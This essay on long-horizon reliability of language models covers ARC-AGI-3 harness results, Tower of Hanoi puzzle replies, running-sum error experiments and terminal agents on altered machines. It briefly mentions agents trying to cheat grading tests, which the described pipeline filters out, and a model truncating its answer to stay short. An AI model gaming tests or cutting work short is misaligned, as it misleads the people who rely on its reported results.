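The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games. Anyone can play 25, and another 55 are for a competition. The remaining 55 are "semi-private": the foundation uses them to test commercial models but does not publish them. Players see a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, they press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. They get no explanation of the rules or the goal, and models are told little more in the prompt than that they are playing a game and should win.

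The games' designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and in the game ls20, random play beats it once in 355 attempts. Later levels are meant to be harder and combine earlier ideas with new ones, so a player who has fully understood level 1 still has more to learn. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives the example of ft09, in which small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Later levels of ft09 add controls that change several tiles at once.

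About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. Each game was therefore solvable by some untrained people, but not necessarily by all. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

### How the scoring favours later levels

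The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the system's own count. The score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Reasoning doesn't count as an action. (The formula printed in the technical report squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.)

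Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score for a game with n levels is

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and it cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. A system that solves only the first level can therefore score at most 1/21, or 4.8%, however few actions it takes. With equal weights, it could score up to 16.7%. Solving the first three levels earns at most 28.6%, and solving all but the last earns at most 71.4%. The foundation chose these weights because a system can pass an early level through limited exploration or even luck.

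In April 2026, the foundation changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player among those who completed it, because under the old rule one lucky choice could set a standard that careful play could not match. The foundation also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would no longer keep an excellent player from a full score. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

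Each level has its own baseline, which partly corrects the score for difficulty. The system is allowed more actions on a level where people need 50 than on one where they need five. The correction is less reliable for later levels, because the baseline includes only people who got that far. In the game ka59, seven of ten people passed level 1 but only three passed level 7, and those three were probably among the better players. A system could fall further behind the baseline on later levels partly because the weaker players had dropped out, which is the same selection effect as in Ord's footnote.

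### First results and what the replays showed

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores are too low to be examples of models failing late in a game. In a set of six-level games, a system that solved only the first level of one game in ten, at the human pace, would score 0.48%. The models mostly either failed at the start or took far too many actions to get past it.

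In May 2026, the foundation examined 160 replays of two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models most often failed by identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated a container by step 4 and the key that dipped it in paint by step 6. It never combined the two actions to copy the target picture and scored 0%.

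Both models also mistook the new games for old ones that looked similar, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. They then wasted actions testing the old games' rules, much as Gemini had searched *Pokémon Blue* for tea.

Two of Opus 4.7's runs passed level 1 and then failed for different reasons. In ka59, the model wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character, but level 1 was forgiving enough for it to finish in 37 actions. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them. The model instead became convinced that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

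In ar25, the model had correctly inferred by step 4 that movements were mirrored, and it cleared level 1. Level 2 added a mirror axis that the player can move, which the model discovered at step 227. It then drifted away from this correct idea and invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip.

The scores for these runs show that passing an early level can reveal little about whether a model understands the game. The ka59 run scored 2.04% out of a possible 3.6% (1/28) for the first of seven levels, which implies about a third more actions than the human baseline. The ar25 run scored 0.15% out of a possible 2.8% for the first of eight levels, which implies more than four times as many actions as the baseline. The ka59 run, in which the model had a false theory, scored almost 14 times as much as the ar25 run, in which its theory was correct. ARC Prize calls progress through early levels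 "a noisy signal of comprehension".

Human results on the same games suggest that harder levels don't fully explain the drop in AI performance. In ka59, two of the seven people who passed level 1 failed level 2, so level 2's difficulty may have contributed. But in ar25, all nine people who passed level 1 also passed level 2.

In ka59, a mistake the model made in level 1 did no harm at the time but caused it to fail level 2. The ar25 run is harder to explain, because the model found the right rule and then lost it. The cause could be poor reasoning, but it could also be that the model couldn't remember why it had believed the rule. The foundation chose both runs as examples, so they don't show how often either problem occurs.

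### What the harness was throwing away

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026, although it had finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness.

Models like Sol write private reasoning before they act. The harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and the brief notes with them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 frames.

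OpenAI kept Sol's private reasoning in its context and, when the context got too long, replaced the older history with a summary instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. With these two changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The clearest example is a six-level game that OpenAI shows in a video comparing the two harnesses. No model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With the new settings, Sol solved all six.

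If the May harness worked the same way, then long before step 227 of the ar25 run it had deleted the frames in which Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement. But OpenAI was describing its own model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether the interface the foundation used for OpenAI's models lacked features that Claude's had. Opus 4.7 may therefore have lost less of its reasoning than Sol did.

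An earlier result had suggested that memory mattered. The technical report describes a harness from Duke University that let Claude Opus 4.6 run code to search the record of its own actions. In a variant of the game tr87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. The foundation attributed the gain to a handcrafted strategy, because the model scored 0% in the game bp35 with or without the harness. But the researchers had developed their harnesses on three other games, so tailoring to tr87 cannot explain the gain. The bp35 result does show that being able to search past actions isn't always enough. At least ten of the 14 people who tried bp35 completed six or more of its nine levels.

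### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, the foundation itself tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in both conditions. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. A second one, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

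| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter. By this measure, a language model could now handle the later levels of a new game.

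With its reasoning preserved, the model gained almost nothing from a higher setting. The differences in that column are small enough to be chance, since the foundation runs each test only once. In the standard harness, the setting mattered a great deal, probably because the model spent much of the extra reasoning repeating what it had worked out a few moves earlier.

In the standard harness, the low reasoning setting unexpectedly did worse than no reasoning. This may be because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that thinking would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards.

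The best score in the standard harness rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, so the model had improved greatly. A widely repeated comparison shows a larger gap, from 7.8% to 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness.

### How much of the failure was lost memory

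Comparing the harnesses comes close to the test of memory that was missing from the chess and Pokémon cases, because the model and games were the same and the games were equally new in both conditions. At maximum effort, Astra fell 37.3 points short of a perfect score in the standard harness but only 1.4 points short in the Provider Adapter, which let the model keep its reasoning and a summary of its history. At low effort, the gap between the harnesses was 80.5 points.

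Unfamiliarity may still have had an effect. Neither condition included a game the model already knew, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a familiar game would have helped. Weak memory also does more damage in unfamiliar games, where prior knowledge can't fill the gaps, as when Claude played a fan-made Pokémon game.

Part of the gap between the two harnesses could also come from the model's unfamiliarity with working without its earlier reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning in view, and they run that way in its products. A harness that removes it takes away information and also puts the model in a situation unlike its training. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, someone would have to train a model without retained reasoning and test it in both harnesses.

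Lost memory explains less of the shortfall for weaker models. Sol still scored 38.3% on the public games after OpenAI's changes, so more than 60 points of its shortfall had other causes, which might include false theories, poor exploration or the difficulty of later levels. The totals also combine all the levels of a game, so they do not directly give the error rate at each level. A higher total could come from solving more levels or from solving the same ones in fewer actions. Only single games, such as the one in OpenAI's video, show that failures on later levels went away. Sol solved all six levels of that game, and no model on the leaderboard had got past the second.

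### Harnesses that check the rules

Better memory alone would not have made the run on ka59 succeed, because the model would have remembered a false rule. The harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, also deals with false rules. It has models write each game's rules as a computer program and test the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far. A rule that worked by luck in level 1 would then probably fail as soon as an observation contradicted it.

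With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% with the official harness. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues replayed any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), Sol scored 85.1% on the same 25 games with a different harness, which had a memory and a model of the game's rules. With the NVIDIA harness, the older GPT-5.5 solved 118 of the 183 levels that *Schema* (2026) counts in the public games.

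Anyone building a harness has access to the public games, so these scores may partly reflect what the builders knew about them. The competition is a better check because its final ranking uses hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs on an open model without internet access and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many design and training choices rather than any single one. Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

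Models that failed almost every game in March's conditions, or their close successors, could get through most levels when these harnesses helped them keep and check what they had learned. The harnesses change several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from remembering more and how much from testing beliefs.

### Whether the games stayed unfamiliar

No model had seen the semi-private games, but after March 2026 every developer could study the public games and train on similar ones. The foundation believes that developers had done something similar with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 on those puzzles, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number for each colour, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

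The same doubt came up in July, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though it doesn't show what Anthropic's training data contained.

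Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower total score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

If developers trained on similar games, scores rose from March to November partly because the models were more familiar with this kind of game. The results would then be weaker evidence that models can now handle anything new. This would not affect the comparison of Astra in two harnesses, because its training was the same in both.

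### Two harnesses for two purposes

ARC Prize now reports scores with both the standard harness and special harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize argues that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It originally refused to use special harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who designed the software around it.

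The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with its developer's own tools for managing context. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, rejected harnesses made for the benchmark. The Decoder quotes him as accepting general settings that "are available to all API users", if the settings and their costs are clear. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal.

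The Provider Adapter allows a fairer comparison with people for studying why performance falls late in an episode. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is still informative about deployed agents that lose context in a similar way.

Results since September show the same gap in models from other companies. Faisal gives scores for three newer models in the standard harness, and the official list in ARC Prize's *Results* gives their best scores:

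| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap is much smaller for Fable 5.2 than for the other two. Fable 5.2 may write more useful notes, or its developer's context tools may add less to them. Many smaller models remain near the bottom of the official list. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. The list does not label the harness used for each score, so we can't tell from it whether these models failed because they lacked memory or for other reasons.

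The foundation does not regard the near-perfect scores as proof of general intelligence. The games have a narrow format, and their rules and goals are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a player can test a rule by repeating an experiment, then rely on it. The games therefore reveal little about what a model does when something it has good reason to rely on stops being true.

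## Long puzzles and running sums, where later steps are not new

The later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game add new ideas, so they are both less familiar and harder than the first. Other tasks repeat the same kind of step throughout. Step 100 of such a task is neither newer nor harder than step 10, so if a model does worse at step 100, the likely causes are the growing context and the model's own earlier mistakes.

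### Where the first mistake came in two puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. The paper started a public argument about whether such models reason at all.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. A simple rule produces every move, so move 1,000 is no harder to choose than move 10. On odd-numbered moves, the player shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, going from the last peg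 back to the first. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a small boat, no equally simple rule for solving the puzzle exists, so the solver has to search for a sequence of crossings that never leaves the wrong people together.

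Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned on, solved nearly every five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With eight disks, it typically made its first wrong move around move 40 or 50, and with ten disks, around move 100. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it made its first wrong move as early as move 4.

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models' training data probably included few of them. Familiarity would then explain the performance gap between the puzzles. But the puzzles also differ in difficulty, since River Crossing requires a search while the other puzzle can be solved by following a rule. The three-pair version is also not obscure, because it closely resembles the classic missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

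Comparing Tower of Hanoi puzzles of different sizes is more informative. The model sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the same as the ten-disk solution, so the early moves were no harder. The model made only 25 attempts at each size, though, so some of the difference may be chance. Zhao found the same thing in chains of calculations, where identical early steps were less reliable when the task was longer.

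### Which findings survived the replies

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures in the original paper. They have since dropped those puzzles, and they note that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards anyway.

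Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the whole solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen attributes it to models cutting their answers short, and one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a wrong move a fifth of the way through.

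Lawsen also argues that writing out thousands of moves tests execution rather than reasoning. In a small number of trials, several models were asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they wrote one with very high accuracy. This shows that they knew the method, perhaps from the many copies of that program on the web, but not that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about whether carrying out the moves counts as reasoning.

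Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate knowing the method from using it by putting an algorithm in the prompt. Performance did not improve on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The Tower of Hanoi result is fair evidence that the model had trouble carrying out the method, although following the recursive algorithm meant keeping track of many nested sub-problems. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weak because the algorithm tries moves and backtracks when they fail, so the model still had to find the solution.

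Later tests with other models found about the same limit for the Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a limit of roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that most open models manage three to five disks and fail completely at six or more.

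The River Crossing result did not hold up as well. Given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. A puzzle with 100 pairs must be rarer on the web than one with five, so these results count against the idea that scarcity explains the failures. But a boat for four lets the solver repeat one short pattern, which the model may have known.

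### A million moves without an error

If the late moves in the Tower of Hanoi are no harder than the early ones, a model that starts afresh at each move should be equally reliable throughout. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to 20 disks. On each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The error rate per move changed very little as the number of disks grew.

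A stable error rate isn't enough for a solution of 1,048,575 moves. At one error in 1,000, which is roughly what Meyerson and colleagues measured, about a thousand moves would be wrong. They therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer had k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

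1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. This assumes that errors are independent, but some moves were much more error-prone than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced the problem, because such answers were often wrong. The complete run, on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, had no errors.

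Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also restarted the model from the current position, yet it failed at eight disks. The most likely reason is that they reused Apple's original prompts, which state the rules but not a strategy. The model had to work out the next move from a half-finished position, without the simple rule or the previous move to guide it. They also did not use voting to catch occasional errors.

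Meyerson and colleagues show that late moves are no harder than early ones when the model sees each move on its own. But their method removes the whole history at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the history's length on performance from the effect of the mistakes in it.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that can separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets a word, looks up the number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. The model needs no outside knowledge or plan, because the numbers are in the dictionary and the user chooses the order of the words.

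Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. The table shows the correct totals over three turns, and what happens if the model makes a mistake of 10 in the second turn but none in the third:

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Total with one mistake |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 |

The run with the mistake fails as a whole because its final total is wrong. Its third turn still counts as correct, since 67 − 64 is 3. Sinha and colleagues call the share of runs without any mistake so far "task accuracy" and the share of single updates that are correct "turn accuracy". Task accuracy falls even when the error rate is constant, so turn accuracy better shows whether reliability is declining.

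The tests covered open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, without thinking. All but the smallest were nearly perfect in the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model needs an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn to get 15 turns right half the time, so Qwen3-32B's average had fallen below that level. Turn accuracy kept falling as the runs went on.

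Models looked up numbers almost perfectly over many turns when that was their only task, and they were just as reliable when they only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Formatting errors were too rare to explain the decline. Models seem to have difficulty keeping a value up to date while doing something else.

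### What planted errors show

To find out why turn accuracy falls, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the models' earlier answers and compared accuracy at turn 100 across histories with different shares of errors. The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors, which points to context length as a cause. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

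When the history was correct, larger models did better over many turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100. They still got worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt also makes it continue a pattern of wrong answers.

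A long record of wrong sums is also unusual, so the unfamiliar history may still contribute to the errors even though each new step is familiar. Carlini's chess experiment, in which absurd earlier moves led to the same board, had the same ambiguity. But the planted errors rule out the explanation that late steps are harder, because the arithmetic at turn 100 was the same kind in every condition.

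It is less certain how much self-conditioning matters outside such tests. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar occurred in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (a shopping simulation), and 20% in GAIA (a set of research questions), but acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such runs is subjective. Pakhomov and colleagues add that the planted-error experiments had no outside environment, so they could not separate a false record from a world that is really in the wrong state.

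### What stops models from repeating their mistakes

Thinking before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models. With thinking turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all correct.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, taught these models to think and may have made them less likely to continue whatever text they see. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so each turn begins with a fresh attempt. The researchers read the thinking and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model that doesn't use its earlier totals presumably has to add up all the words again. If so, thinking let the models avoid relying on a running total rather than teaching them to carry one more reliably.

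Other remedies worked less well:

- Asking models to reason step by step, without the special training, did not remove the effect. They stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the context.
- Asking models to check their earlier total at each turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.
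- Showing the model only the most recent turns helped considerably. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs, but it would fail in a task that depends on older information.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn brought only a small gain.

The weak result for voting contrasts with its success in the Tower of Hanoi, where Meyerson and colleagues gave each voter a clean, short prompt. Voters given the same faulty history are more likely to make the same mistake, and a vote cannot correct an error that most of them share.

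Training on artificial mistakes isn't an easy substitute for reinforcement learning either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into worked solutions and trained models to notice and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly even on simple tasks, and models that noticed their own errors often repeated them. The inserted errors differed from the models' own. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because a model learns from its own attempts, much as DAgger's learners did.

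### A wrong value that persists

A mistake can also do lasting damage without making further mistakes more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, add two numbers, and report any code that had appeared before.

The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. Serval then raised one count in the history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high up to 20 steps later. Those later steps would all be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy, because each added one to the previous count. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

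Irrelevant text can also disturb such a value, as the model's own mistakes can. When a block of it came before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. The same text had no clear effect on the model's ability to add the two numbers. Carrying a value forward therefore seems easier to disrupt than working on the current input, at least in this small model. Serval's count stayed accurate without the irrelevant text, while the running sum failed within a few dozen turns, probably because adding one is much easier than a lookup followed by a two-digit addition.

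The model's error rate in spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. This was partly because the task got harder: a code from 150 or 300 records earlier can only reappear late in a run, and the model missed many of those. For codes that reappeared after five or 40 records, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it got no worse at spotting repeats of equal difficulty. But it also reported new codes as repeats more often, once in the first half and 39 times in the second. By then it had more old codes to confuse them with, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of those extra codes from that of the longer context.

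### How many additions fit in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list whose sum they got right at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, even very large models could not manage more than about six words. With thinking, the results for 2025's leading models were:

| Model | Additions in one answer |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
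| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 1,900. Both companies have since released several stronger models, so the table shows 2025 performance, not the current limit.

Numbers can be added in any order, so a model can sum them in groups and combine the results instead of carrying one total through 2,176 steps in a row. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, where order does matter. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it they could again handle substantially longer chains.

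### Losing the exact state during long reasoning

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about thinking. In its main test, the model must turn a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target list by swapping neighbouring items. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Across 12 models, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

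A constant error rate does not fit these figures. If a model gets through ten steps 78% of the time, it should get through 30 steps 0.78³ = 47% of the time, well above the 34% that GPT-4o achieved. Guo and colleagues propose instead that the error rate rises steadily with the number of steps. For GPT-4o, their estimate of the error rate at step i is

0.02 + 0.001·i

which gives 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30. The chance of getting through m steps without an error is then at most

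exp(−0.02·m − 0.001·m(m + 1)/2)

This comes to 77% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30. The researchers chose the two numbers to fit the same results, so the close match is not independent support.

The curve compares different puzzles, so it does not prove that the error rate rises within a single puzzle. A puzzle that needs 30 swaps may be harder from its first step than one that needs ten, because it has far more wrong ways to begin. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they use puzzle depth as a stand-in for position within the reasoning.

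Their comparison of claimed and actual states is better evidence that models lose track. While solving a puzzle, a model writes down lists as the results of its swaps. The researchers applied the same swaps to the starting list to find the lists that actually resulted. They divided the number of lists in both sets by the number in either. This overlap fell from 0.83 at depth 5 to 0.23 at depth 30 and 0.04 at depth 50. A bad plan cannot lower the score by itself, because the check uses whatever swaps the model chose.

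Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the design of transformers, whose attention spreads over more text as the reasoning grows. The support for this is limited. Attention was more spread out where accuracy was lower, but both change with depth, and by the researchers' own estimate the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. Extra training on correct solutions raised accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points, but they tried this on only one model, which had 8 billion parameters. Cutting another model's maximum context from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 made no difference, although the reasoning was much shorter than 8,000 tokens, so the cut did not remove any of it.

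### Whether the two results conflict

DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100 numbers in one answer with at least 80% accuracy, but its accuracy on the swap puzzles fell to 50% at depth 29. The tasks differ enough to explain much of this gap. In a running sum, the model is given every step and has to track only one number, while in the swap puzzles it has to find the steps itself and track the order of up to 16 items.

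The claims about thinking also concern different situations. In the multi-turn sums, thinking protected a model from the effects of its wrong answers in earlier turns, and the software deleted each stretch of thinking before the next turn. In the swap puzzles, the whole solution had to fit into one stretch of thinking, where the model could still see its earlier mistakes. Guo and colleagues found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely, which resembles self-conditioning within the reasoning.

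Two claims in *The Deterministic Horizon* are too strong. Guo and colleagues argue that long reasoning causes the failures, but they did not test the models without reasoning, and asking for longer reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point. They also present about 20 to 30 exact steps as a limit set by the architecture. GPT-5's 2,176 additions are exact steps too, so any such limit must depend heavily on the model and on how much it must track.

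Stronger models still have limits of this kind when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on circuits of increasing depth. At depth 15, Sol answered all ten problems correctly and Opus six. At depths of 127 and 255, the accuracy of both models collapsed, even though every request ran to completion. When the models could write and run code, both solved all ten shallow problems, and their accuracy fell much less at greater depths. Guo and colleagues found a similar gain on swap puzzles deeper than 20, where models scored between 17% and 42% on their own and between 76% and 94% with an exact solver. In both cases, a program kept track of the state, and the model only had to set up the problem and read the result.

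## Terminal agents on machines that break an expectation

Terminal agents are language models that operate a computer by typing commands and reading the output until they declare the task finished. They might repair a broken installation, summarise log files or start a server, and a grading script then checks the result. At almost every step, they leave part of the work to a program and rely on it behaving as usual.

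The instructions describe what the agent is to produce but usually include little about the machine. An agent that plans to save a report in a certain folder relies on the folder being writable, and one that takes a command from a manual relies on the installed tool being the version the manual describes. These expectations are correct on most machines. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when one is wrong.

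### Breaking one expectation at a time

A random change to a machine might not affect the agent at all, or might make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built an automated pipeline that starts from solutions that work:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times. The pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the trajectories and lists the expectations they relied on that the instructions do not guarantee.
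3. It designs a change to the machine that breaks one of these expectations, and writes a new solution that copes with the change. The instructions and the grading standard stay the same.
4. The pipeline discards the altered task unless the new solution passes and the original reference solution fails.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times with no hint about the change. The task survives if at least one attempt succeeds, every successful attempt dealt with the change, and no attempt tried to cheat the tests.

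This produces pairs of tasks with the same goal, whereas the *Pokémon* games Hu compared differed in length and layout. The adaptation gap is an agent's success rate on the ordinary tasks minus its success rate on the altered ones.

### An archive with the wrong names

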